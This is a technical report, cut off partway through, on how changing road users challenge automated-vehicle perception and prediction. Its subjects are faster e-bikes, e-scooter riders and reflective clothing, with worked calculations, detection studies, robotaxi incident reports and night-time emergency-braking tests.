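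| Rider's speed | View needed for a 4-second turn | Warning time with a 20-metre view | Distance the rider needs to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 17 m | 4.8 s | 6 m |
| 25 km/h | 28 m | 2.9 s | 13 m |
| 45 km/h | 50 m | 1.6 s | 32 m |

If a rider travelling at 15 km/h was just out of sight when the robotaxi started, the robotaxi clears the path 0.8 seconds before the rider arrives. The 20-metre view is enough only for riders travelling at up to 20 / 4 = 5 m/s, or 18 km/h, which is slower than the average ordinary bicycle in the Dutch survey. A rider at 25 km/h would arrive during the turn but has room to stop. A rider at 45 km/h needs 32 metres to stop but has only 20, so the robotaxi has to prevent the collision by itself.

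The fastest riders need not cause most of the conflicts. A rider who is hidden when the turn begins will arrive before it ends if he or she is between D and v · T metres away. If q such riders pass per hour, the expected number in that stretch is

q · (T − D / v) / 3600

Suppose 120 riders an hour come from the hidden side, all at 15 km/h. None can arrive in time to cause a conflict, because the bracket in the formula is negative. If 60 of them switch to electric bicycles and ride at 25 km/h, the formula gives 60 × 1.12 / 3600 ≈ 0.019, or about one conflict in every 54 turns. Three speed pedelecs an hour at 45 km/h would add one conflict in every 500 turns. Ordinary electric bicycles cause far more of the conflicts in this example, though a crash with a speed pedelec would probably be worse.

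The robotaxi can reduce the danger by creeping forward. Suppose its sensor is 8 metres short of the path, and the corner of the building is 2 metres ahead of the sensor and 5 metres to the side. The sensor can then see 5 × 8 / 2 = 20 metres along the path. After the robotaxi moves forward 1 metre, the view is 5 × 7 / 1 = 35 metres, and after another half metre it is 65 metres. A sensor at the front corner of the car gives the same longer view without creeping. The robotaxi can also drive slowly enough that it remains able to stop before the path for as long as possible. If it can still stop during the first 1.5 seconds of the turn, only the remaining 2.5 seconds count, and a view of 20 metres is enough for riders at up to 29 km/h.

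The required distance also sets a minimum detection range for the sensors. If the perception software needs half a second to confirm that a distant shape is a moving cyclist, a rider at 45 km/h comes 6 metres closer in that time, so the sensors must detect the rider at 56 metres rather than 50. A developer who tested detection only out to 40 metres, because riders used to be slower, would have no evidence that the robotaxi can make this turn safely, even with a clear view.

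### Acceleration, braking and swerving

The speed studies contain little about agility, but Schleinitz and colleagues compared how riders pulled away from a standstill. After 2.5 seconds, speed pedelecs were on average more than 2 km/h faster than the other bicycles, and after 5 seconds nearly 5 km/h faster, an extra acceleration of about 0.3 m/s². Ordinary pedelecs pulled away no faster than bicycles without a motor. The nine speed-pedelec riders were all men and younger on average than the other riders, so the motor may account for only part of their advantage. The bicycles date from 2012, and newer or modified motors may perform differently. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat lists unexpectedly fast starts and overtaking among the reckless behaviour that people associate with fatbikes, but gives no measurements.

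These studies give no figures for how hard each type of rider brakes or swerves. Herteleer and colleagues estimate that most speed pedelecs weigh 30 to 40 kg with battery, lock and luggage, and warn that the extra mass may affect handling when the rider brakes suddenly. Marko and colleagues expected bicycles to become more agile as well as faster. The acceleration data support this for speed pedelecs, but it is still unclear whether electric bicycles swerve more sharply. A motor does not increase sideways grip, but a rider who steers round a pothole at 25 km/h needs (25 / 15)² ≈ 2.8 times the sideways acceleration required to follow the same line at 15 km/h.

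A rider who accelerates sideways at a constant rate a moves ½ · a · t² metres to the side in t seconds. In 1.5 seconds, that is 1.1 metres at 1 m/s² and 2.25 metres at 2 m/s², which requires the rider to lean only about 12 degrees. If a robotaxi passes with Germany's minimum clearance of 1.5 metres and holds its course, a rider accelerating at 1 m/s² comes within 40 centimetres of it in that time, and one accelerating at 2 m/s² hits it.

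However, assuming 2 m/s² for every rider would be impractical. A rider could swerve to either side, so the robotaxi would have to stay out of a space that, after 1.5 seconds, is 4.5 metres wide plus the rider's own width, and it could hardly ever overtake. A developer could use the larger value where the rider has a reason to swerve, such as a pothole or a parked car whose door might open, and the smaller one on a clear stretch.

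Overtaking a faster cyclist also takes more time and road. In the earlier example, a robotaxi at 50 km/h overtook a cyclist at 20 km/h and needed 3.6 seconds over the centre line and at least 100 metres of empty road. If the cyclist rides at 30 km/h, the robotaxi needs 5.4 seconds and 150 metres, and at 40 km/h almost 11 seconds and 300 metres. The car is also beside the rider for longer, about 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h instead of 0.8, and in that time a swerve at 1 m/s² carries the rider 0.7 metres instead of 0.3. A planner that learned from slower cyclists which gaps to accept may therefore start to overtake when there is too little room to finish. Staying behind a faster cyclist also delays the car less. Following for 500 metres takes 60 seconds at 30 km/h instead of 90 seconds at 20 km/h, so the planner should overtake less often than it used to.

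### Predicting riders on electric bicycles

A prediction model trained on slower riders can predict that a faster rider will arrive later than they do, even when it is given the rider's current speed, because it also learned what riders usually do next. Suppose a cyclist approaches a hill at 20 km/h, and the crossing is 40 metres up the slope. If the model predicts that the cyclist will slow to 10.4 km/h, the average for ordinary bicycles at the hilly sites in New Zealand, it will predict that the climb takes 13.8 seconds. An electric bicycle travelling at the electric-bicycle average of 19.2 km/h would take 7.5 seconds. A robotaxi that planned to turn between those two times would be in the rider's way.

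Research on predicting cyclists' movements is less mature than research on predicting cars or pedestrians. *Great GATsBi* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly modelled cyclists like pedestrians, although a cyclist moves like a vehicle while keeping some of a pedestrian's freedom to manoeuvre. It proposes a model that represents both physical motion and the influence of neighbouring riders. The data came from an experiment in which many people cycled round a closed loop with no junctions or cars, so the results don't show how well the model would predict riders at a crossing.

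A brief search found no published test of trajectory prediction that reports results separately for electric-bicycle riders, though one may exist. Recordings suitable for such a test are available. For *Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes* (2024), researchers filmed three crossroads in Ningbo, China, for ten hours each and used software to track electric bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles turning right, obtaining 503 samples of interactions. Chinese electric bicycles may be too different from European ones for the results to apply in Europe, but a developer could use the same method there.

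Such a test should report whether predictions are early or late. Suppose one model predicts half of the riders' arrivals one second too late and half one second too early, while another predicts every arrival one second too late. Both have an average absolute error of one second, but the second model is much more dangerous at a cycle path. The test should subtract the actual arrival time from the predicted one, keep the sign, and show the results for each gradient and each type of bicycle, with the types labelled by hand.

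An automated vehicle does not need to assume the speed of a rider who is in full view and moving steadily, because it can measure that speed by radar or from successive lidar positions. If the rider is 40 metres away and doing 45 km/h, the vehicle can calculate that the rider will arrive in 3.2 seconds, and wait. It is probably better at this than a human driver, who may assume that a cyclist sitting upright is slow.

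An automated vehicle cannot measure the speed of a rider hidden behind a building, so its planner must assume a maximum speed for any rider who might be there. IEEE 2846 leaves the choice of such limits to the developer. The assumed speed determines how far the vehicle creeps forward before it turns.

Current speed is also a poor predictor of arrival time when a rider is about to accelerate. Suppose a cyclist is waiting at a red light 10 metres from the crossing point, and the planner requires a gap of 5 seconds, 4 for the turn and 1 as a margin. At an invented but plausible acceleration of 0.8 m/s², the cyclist arrives 5 seconds after the light changes, so the planner accepts the gap. A speed pedelec waiting at the same light has the same measured speed of zero, but with the additional 0.3 m/s² measured in Germany, it arrives after 4.3 seconds, which uses up most of the margin.

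## New kinds of road user that the system has no category for

Some newer vehicles, such as e-scooters, fit none of the categories that developers originally chose, so perception software may mislabel their riders or fail to detect them. It can still correctly label the rider of an electric bicycle as a cyclist, although the prediction software may be wrong about how the bicycle will move.

### How a fixed list of categories works

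An object detector typically draws a box around each object in an image and computes a score for every category on a list, such as pedestrian, cyclist and car. A common final step, called softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z_k is the score for category k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose an image of an e-scooter rider scores 3 for pedestrian, 1.5 for cyclist and −2 for car. The softmax formula converts these scores to 81%, 18% and under 1%, so the detector outputs "pedestrian". An object that resembles nothing on the detector's list of categories can score 6 points lower on each, at −3, −4.5 and −8, and still get the same percentages, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as the probability that a label is correct, because they rest on the "closed world"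 assumption that the list is complete.

Some detectors score each category separately and discard any box whose best score is too low, so they don't have to assign every object to a known category. But the planner may then receive no information about the discarded object, which is usually worse than receiving a wrong label.

Abrecht and colleagues expect e-scooter riders to be labelled "pedestrian", an understandable mistake because the rider stands upright and the scooter takes up few pixels. Sometimes the label comes from the annotators rather than the detector. Rasch and Pai (2026) point out in *MicroVision* that existing image sets may put pedestrians and riders of small vehicles in one category, "person". A detector that outputs "person" for a rider is then correct by its training labels, but that category is too coarse for predicting motion.

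### What the wrong label does to the prediction

In 2 seconds, a person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.8 metres and an e-scooter rider at 20 km/h covers 11. If the system labels the rider a pedestrian and assumes that all pedestrians move at walking speed, it predicts a position 8 metres behind the true one.

A system that measures the rider's speed can avoid most of that error, but it may still be wrong about what the rider does next. Suppose its prediction model has learned that people approaching a kerb usually stop there. Someone walking can stop within a step or so, but a rider braking at 4 m/s² from 20 km/h needs 3.9 metres, not counting reaction time. A rider who is 3 metres from the kerb and hasn't begun to brake will therefore enter the road, even if the model predicts a stop at the kerb.

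In *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) warn that mistaking a pedestrian for an e-scooter rider, or the reverse, could trigger needless emergency braking, and a following car might hit the vehicle from behind.

### Experiments on detecting e-scooter riders

The earliest of these experiments are out of date because newer detectors have replaced the ones they used. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, drove a car with six cameras and recorded 83 interactions with e-scooter riders. They used an existing detector to find people, enlarged the box around each person to include the area where a scooter would be, and trained a second network to decide whether the person was riding one. The second network was right on 91% of 2,497 cropped images from a separate day.

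The result was worse on whole street images, where the system had to find the riders first. It correctly identified 127 of 171 riders (74%), labelled 13 as pedestrians and missed 31, many of them far away. The unfamiliar scooter was probably not the main reason for the misses, because the same detector found 82% of the riders but only 63% of the pedestrians. This doesn't show that riders are easier to find, since the pedestrians may have been further away or more crowded.

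Gilroy and colleagues tested how well riders can be recognized when they are partly hidden. They collected 1,130 images from public sources, 543 of e-scooter riders and 587 of other people, with between 0 and 99% of each person hidden. In many of the images, they had pasted the obstacle over the rider. On these 1,130 images, the method of Apurv and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.439. Gilroy and colleagues enlarged the box further when its shape suggested that part of the person was hidden, and used a larger classifier. These changes raised accuracy to 0.599, a gain of 15.93 percentage points, which they report as a 15.93% improvement.

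Even the better result, 0.599, is poor. A program that was given the position of every person and always answered "not an e-scooter rider" would be right for 587 of the 1,130 images, or 52%. The test was deliberately severe, and pasted obstacles may be harder or easier than real parked cars, so 0.599 does not estimate accuracy on an ordinary street. Accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden, so a rider emerging from behind a van is hard to classify just when the vehicle has least time to respond.

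From July 2024 to June 2025, Rasch and Pai filmed streets, pavements and cycle paths in Gothenburg, Sweden, while walking or riding a bicycle or e-scooter. Their data set has 8,706 images and 34,866 labelled objects, including 5,091 e-scooter riders, who have their own category. They trained three detectors and tested them on scenes that were not in the training data. The table gives the mean average precision of RF-DETR, the best detector overall. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and places boxes more accurately.

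| Category | Small in the image | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 0.499 | 0.816 | 0.950 | 0.889 |
| Cyclist | 0.332 | 0.725 | 0.932 | 0.813 |
| Pedestrian | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 | 0.629 |
| Parked e-scooter | 0.226 | 0.583 | 0.879 | 0.702 |

Once the detector was trained with a category for e-scooter riders and a few thousand examples, it scored higher on them than on cyclists or pedestrians. Current detectors therefore seem able to learn to recognize e-scooter riders. The scores can't be compared directly with the earlier accuracy figures, and they come from one city, mostly in daylight and good weather. The cameras were at handlebar height on a scooter or bicycle, or in a walker's hand, so a car's cameras would have a different view.

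Riders who look small are usually far away, so the low score for them means the system may label an approaching rider late. Rasch and Pai note that distant people pose less immediate risk, but a robotaxi at 50 km/h and an oncoming rider at 20 km/h close a 40-metre gap in about 2 seconds, so a late label leaves the robotaxi little time to react.

There is still little research on the subject. *Towards Autonomous Riding* (2025), a review of automation for two-wheelers, counts at most ten papers published in the previous three years on detecting riders and e-scooters. None of the three experiments tested the software of a commercial robotaxi, which may perform better or worse.

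### Incidents with a scooter and a delivery robot

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit an empty robotaxi operated by Amazon-owned Zoox and fell beside it. According to Zoox's submission to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi had stopped and then began to move, but did not touch the rider. In the company's earlier account, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi was turning at low speed, continued its turn and then stopped. The rider had minor injuries from the initial collision. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

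The recall report attributes this to a tracking defect, not a failure to recognise a scooter. At speeds below 0.5 m/s, the software could lose track of a person lying at certain places right next to the vehicle. The same could have happened to a pedestrian who tripped. E-scooters would make the defect matter more only if they led to more people falling beside vehicles, and the report contains no evidence on that.

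On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles collided with a newer kind of road user, a pavement delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics. According to Waymo's filing with the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the robot crossed against a red hand signal and stopped in the street. The robotaxi began to turn right, the robot started moving again, and the robotaxi hit it at 4 mph. The filing records damage to both machines, but TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reported that neither was damaged.

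Waymo told TechCrunch that its system had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard before the impact. Neither account attributes the collision to a wrong category. But a correct label can still be too broad to help predict movement. "Inanimate object" covers both a rubbish bin and a delivery robot, though only the robot is likely to start moving. Waymo also said that its vehicles take more care around pedestrians and children, so an object's category affects how much room it gets.

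### How Uber's test car lost a pedestrian's path

The best-documented example of a category error comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on 18 March 2018. NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did, and Uber later changed that software. The woman was not a new kind of road user, because people pushed bicycles across roads long before automated cars existed.

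Uber's system could label an object a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its category, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the past positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
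| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

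The system detected her in time but did not determine that she was crossing. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 3.5 metres sideways between 5.2 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, almost the width of a lane there. Estimating movement requires at least two positions, but each time the system gave her a new label, it had only one usable position.

The car still had room to stop when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at 44.6 mph and was about 52 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres if the system had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly.

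The lost path was one of several failures. When the system detected the emergency, it was designed to wait one second before braking, and not to brake at full strength if that could only soften the crash, not prevent it. The human operator was supposed to watch the road but was looking down, and phone records show that she was streaming a television show. NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators.

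Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted her crossing and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the positions.

An object with no category of its own seems especially likely to cause this flickering, because it may resemble a pedestrian in one image and a cyclist in the next. The original confusion also persists. Rasch and Pai trained detectors, one of which correctly found pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes added a second box labelled "cyclist".

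### Adding a category

The obvious remedy is to add "e-scooter rider" to the system's categories. Results from Gothenburg suggest that this works, but it took a year of filming. To reduce manual labelling, Rasch and Pai had a detector label each batch of images and three people correct the labels. They then trained the detector on the corrections before it labelled the next batch.

A developer also has to correct the old data. Suppose an existing set contains 2 million people labelled as pedestrians and 1% of them are on e-scooters. Training on those images together with the new ones would give the detector conflicting labels for e-scooter riders, so someone must find and correct the 20,000 wrong labels. Engineers then have to add examples of how riders move to the prediction step's training data and repeat the tests for pedestrians and cyclists, since adding a category can make the detector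 misclassify some that it used to identify correctly.

The list of relevant objects will still be incomplete. Marko and colleagues ask when such a list is long enough, but give no rule for deciding. Rasch and Pai left out mopeds and large delivery bicycles because they were rare in Gothenburg, and did not include monowheels either. Leaving out rare vehicles is reasonable when building a balanced data set, but it means each new kind of vehicle has to become fairly common before it gets a category.

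An easier measure is to pass several possible labels to the planner instead of only the most likely one. If a figure is 60% likely to be a pedestrian and 40% likely to be a cyclist, the vehicle can leave room for both kinds of movement. For an e-scooter rider, the motion model for cyclists may be usable until a better one exists. This doesn't help if the detector assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

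### Predicting motion without a category

A developer can also add a general category for moving objects that don't fit any other category. Uber's "other" category did this poorly because the system predicted that every object in it would stay still. A safer version would store the object's past positions, measure its speed and direction, and allow for a wide range of possible movements.

Suppose an unknown object is moving at 20 km/h and could accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 2 m/s². At a constant speed and direction, it would be 11 metres ahead after 2 seconds. With those manoeuvres, it could be anywhere within ½ · 2 · 2² = 4 metres of that point, a circle wider than two ordinary lanes. If the system could identify the object as something that rarely exceeds 1 m/s², the radius would be 2 metres and the area a quarter as large. A vehicle that cannot identify the object has to slow down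 or wait more often.

Stationary objects are harder to handle, because a robotaxi that treated every unidentified box as a paused delivery robot would slow down for bins and parcels. A record of past positions helps too, since something that was moving ten seconds ago can probably move again, but the record does not help with a robot that was already standing still when the vehicle arrived.

Lidar and radar can detect an object without identifying it, because both record reflections from whatever is there. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between neighbouring beams is 17 centimetres at 50 metres. A scooter's narrow stem may fall between two beams, but a rider's body about 50 centimetres wide reflects around three beams in each row. Software can group these points into a solid object and follow it from scan to scan, even if the sensor misses the scooter.

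Such grouping may merge two people walking close together, or treat spray or steam as an obstacle. Radar can measure speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor. Someone crossing at a right angle to the line of sight has almost no speed in that direction, so the system must work out their crossing speed from successive positions. Uber's car had both lidar and radar, and both detected the pedestrian before any camera-based label could have mattered. A system that detects objects without categories therefore also needs to track them and predict their movement without categories.

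Using these methods together is probably the most dependable approach. Motion tracking that ignores labels gives some protection as soon as a new kind of vehicle appears. Once developers have enough examples, they can add a specific category, and the robotaxi can then drive less cautiously around that kind of vehicle.

### Automated vehicles as new road users

Robotaxis and delivery robots are new road users. A detector will normally label another company's robotaxi correctly as a car, but a prediction model trained on human drivers may predict that it will slightly exceed the speed limit or edge into a gap. This is a concept shift for prediction, because the vehicle looks familiar but its likely next move has changed.

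Two cautious machines can also block each other. After the collision in Los Angeles, the Waymo and the delivery robot stayed locked together for about a minute, according to TechCrunch. A person was supervising the robot remotely at the time, so the encounter wasn't purely between automated systems.

Marko and colleagues suggested that people may also behave differently around automated vehicles. This is plausible because a pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis always stop has less reason to wait for a gap in traffic. Others may keep a greater distance because they don't trust a car without a driver. These effects could cancel out on average but still make individual pedestrians harder to predict.

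The collision reports described above cannot show whether people step out in front of robotaxis more often than in front of ordinary cars, because they contain no comparison with human drivers. A useful study would record both kinds of vehicle on the same streets at the same hours, and count how often people step out at a given distance and speed. If the true rates were 3% for robotaxis and 2% for ordinary cars, researchers would need about 3,800 encounters with each kind of vehicle for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to repeat the study, since people may behave differently once robotaxis are no longer a novelty.

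Any such change would affect the data that developers train on. Recordings from human-driven cars show how people respond to human drivers, while a robotaxi's own recordings show how they respond to its current software. Marko and colleagues note that a vehicle's choices also alter what others do, for example when it passes an obstacle on one side and leaves them less room. If an update makes a robotaxi yield more readily, pedestrians may learn to step out sooner, and recordings made before the update will then understate how often this happens.

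## Sports clothing, reflective clothing and face masks

A change of clothes can make pedestrians harder to detect even if they behave as before, which is a covariate shift for perception software. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey of the field, named varied clothing and poses as reasons why people are hard to detect. Later track tests have shown that reflective clothing can prevent some cars from braking at night. Evidence on masks comes mostly from face-analysis software, which performs a different task from detecting a whole person.

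### How clothing affects what the sensors record

A detector learns to associate colours with the objects that usually have them. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a system that learns to classify anything yellow as a road sign because its training data was collected in fair weather, when nobody was wearing a yellow raincoat. In a magazine article, the software company Ansys (2020) described a detector that repeatedly found pedestrians along a street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest. The article gives no failure rate, so it only illustrates the problem. Koopman (2026), a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, still lists people dressed in yellow as an edge case, which he defines as something that training has not covered sufficiently, however common it is.

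Contrast is the difference in brightness between a person and the background. If the same light falls on both, and they reflect shares r_p and r_b of it, the contrast is

(r_p − r_b) / r_b

Suppose the road reflects 10% of the light, black clothes 5% and white clothes 80%. The contrast with the road is −0.5 for black and +7 for white, while a grey coat that reflects 10% has none. Extra street lighting does not change these ratios if it falls equally on the person and the road, though it reduces noise in the image. The position of the lamps therefore matters, and the US highway authority recommends placing them at least 3 metres before a crossing so that pedestrians look brighter than their background.

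Clothing also changes a person's outline. A long coat hides the gap between the legs, and a rain cape hides the arms. The cape also conceals the swing of the limbs, which a detector may rely on if it uses several images in a row.

How clothing appears depends on the sensor. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night a strip on a sleeve can look far brighter to a car's camera than the cloth around it. Lidar uses infrared light, which two equally black jackets may reflect quite differently. A retroreflector can also return a lidar pulse strong enough to overload the sensor. Radar waves mostly pass through dry cloth and reflect from the body, so clothing should affect radar least.

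### Why tests of emergency braking are indirect evidence

The best public evidence on clothing comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. This is because AEB is common in ordinary cars, which independent testers can buy and take to a track, while robotaxis are not for sale in the same way.

An ADS may do better than these cars because it usually has more sensors, including lidar, which may detect a person the camera misses. But the Uber crash in Tempe showed that detection by lidar and radar does not guarantee that a vehicle will brake.

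AEB can also react later than a robotaxi, because the driver is responsible for the car. Manufacturers can let it wait until a crash is nearly certain, which avoids false alarms. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at full strength stops in a little over 6 metres. A robotaxi that takes half a second to respond and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 26 metres, so it has to detect the pedestrian much earlier. When a car fails to brake in an AEB test, the cause may also be the braking decision rather than the detector. These tests can show that clothing affects some camera-based systems, but not how often a robotaxi would fail.

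### The Insurance Institute's night test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey (2025) describe the full method in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They tested 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar.

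Each car approached a crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and 20 lux is the level recommended for US crossings.

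The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53 (2%). The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Outfit and headlights | Street light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams | 0 / 10 / 20 lux | 0 / 9 / 39% | 30 / 31 / 84% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
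| Running jacket, low beams | 0 / 10 / 20 lux | 0 / 0 / 0% | 53 / 58 / 62% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0 / 10 / 20 lux | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 82 / 100% |
| White, low beams | 0 / 10 / 20 lux | 0 / 95 / 62% | 38 / 33 / 32% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Black, high beams | 0 lux | 40% | 68% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda ever slowed for the reflective strips, although human drivers find them especially easy to recognise because the moving points of light reveal a walking body. The running jacket had opposite effects on the two cars. On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes, while the Honda did not slow for it at any light level. A runner who buys the jacket to be safer may therefore be at greater risk in front of some cars.

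The Honda's average for white clothes fell from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux, despite the extra light, but each figure comes from at most six runs, so two failures would be enough to explain the drop. Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition after two clear successes or two clear failures in a row, and they did not test for statistical significance. The result for the strips is better supported, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked in about 12 runs each, two in each of six conditions.

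The Subaru's single failure may have been worse than the press release suggests. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80% in that run. But Kidd and Spivey report an average speed reduction of 98% over all 53 runs, and if the reduction was 100% in the other 52, it must have been no more than about 20% in the failed run. The 82% in the table is probably an average over several runs, most of them with a 100% reduction.

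The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the institute's regular night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly for it, and recommend that testing organisations vary its clothing. A developer who validates an ADS with one dummy in one outfit also risks designing too narrowly.

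### The automobile association's test of workwear

Roadworkers' clothing normally has reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, a combination IIHS did not test. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested it in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (October 2025), using a shirt and trousers that meet Class 3 of the US standard for high-visibility clothing. Each car approached at 40 km/h while a dummy crossed its path at 5 km/h. In the night runs, the cars used low beams and there was no street lighting. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

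| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, workwear | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

At night, the Honda braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes, but with workwear it gave no warning and never braked. Workwear appears to make almost no difference in the totals, so a developer who reports a single average across vehicle versions or camera types could miss a failure like this.

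Five runs are too few to rule out chance. If clothing made no difference and the Honda braked in three of ten runs, all three would fall among the five with ordinary clothes about one time in 12. The Malibu's improvement from one to three is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The run-by-run results for the Malibu also show why braking is a poor measure of detection. When the dummy wore workwear at night, the car gave its two earliest warnings at distances of 15.8 and 18.1 metres. In those two runs it braked later than in the other three and hit the dummy at 33 and 17 km/h, so a late first detection did not cause the delay in braking.

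In AAA's daytime tests with ordinary clothes, the Tesla's emergency brakes never activated. The car avoided three collisions only because AAA's drivers released the accelerator after a warning, which in the Tesla starts regenerative braking. An ADS has no such driver, so those three results do not apply to it.

### Where the two tests agree

In both tests, a Honda never braked for reflective clothing at night, while at least one other car handled nearly every condition. The CR-V slowed for black and white clothes under 20 lux of street light, so darkness alone does not explain its failure to brake for the jacket and the strips. Together with the Accord's result, this makes chance an unlikely explanation for the Hondas. It is much less clear how common the problem is among other makes, because the two tests cover only seven cars. By comparison, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses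 to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, an IIHS analysis of performance by day and night, used 5,894 runs with 212 vehicles.

The cause is also unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of one human form, and that fluorescent fabric between the strips might prevent this by filling in the outline. The Malibu and the Tesla did at least as well with workwear as without it, which fits this idea, but the Accord's results do not. Nobody has published results for one car with both outfits, so the difference could come from the fabric or from the cars.

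In AAA's daytime runs, the Accord avoided the dummy in workwear every time, so the colour and cut of the clothes were not enough to cause the failure. The strips' reflection of the headlights is a more likely cause, perhaps because the camera darkened the rest of the image to compensate. Checking this would require the camera's recordings and the detector's output, which neither organisation published.

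The results will also become outdated. AAA ran the same night test in 2019 with older versions of these four models, and none avoided the dummy in any of 16 runs. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. A new software version could just as quickly remove or introduce a weakness with reflective clothing.

### Sports kit, bulky coats and costumes

Unlike the running jacket, most sports clothing is not reflective. A football shirt or running tights mainly change a pedestrian's colour and outline, and a detector trained on varied summer clothes may cope well with both. Events are harder because thousands of people wear the same thing in the same streets. Suppose a detector normally misses 1% of pedestrians at a certain distance, but misses 5% of those in a club's new shirt. If 20,000 of a million encounters a year involve the shirt, the yearly miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.08%, but the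 rate outside the stadium on the evening of a match is close to 5% because most people there are wearing the shirt.

Research on partly hidden pedestrians gives some guidance on coats, capes and umbrellas. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined how pedestrian detectors perform when particular body parts are hidden. At one setting, hidden ankles, knees or hips raised the share of missed pedestrians by 21.1 percentage points on average. The increase was 12.2 points for hidden wrists, elbows or shoulders, and 4.7 points for hidden eyes, ears or noses. The detectors were also worse at finding people standing with their legs together than people in mid-stride.

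These figures suggest that an ankle-length coat is a greater concern than a hat or scarf. They probably exaggerate the coat's effect, however, because the legs were typically behind a parked car, whereas a coat hides the knees but still has roughly the shape of a person and moves with the wearer. An open umbrella is more like an ordinary obstacle, but it usually hides the head and shoulders, which matter less to these detectors than the legs. A full-body mascot costume can change the whole outline, so results for individual joints are little help in predicting its effect.

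To find out whether gradual changes in fashion matter, a developer could train one detector on images from 2021 and another on images from 2026, then test each on new images from both years. If people's appearance has changed, each detector should do worse on the other's year, whereas both will do worse on the 2026 images if those are harder, perhaps because it rained more. The cameras, streets, seasons and times of day have to match, or the test will measure those differences too. Even then, new vehicles or repainted crossings could produce the same pattern, so the developer would have to compare the missed pedestrians by type of clothing.

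### Face masks and software that reads faces

An automated car's prediction software can use the direction of a pedestrian's head or gaze to estimate whether they have noticed the car. If the car may hand control back to a driver, an interior camera can check whether the driver is awake and looking ahead. Both systems usually begin by finding the face and then its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.

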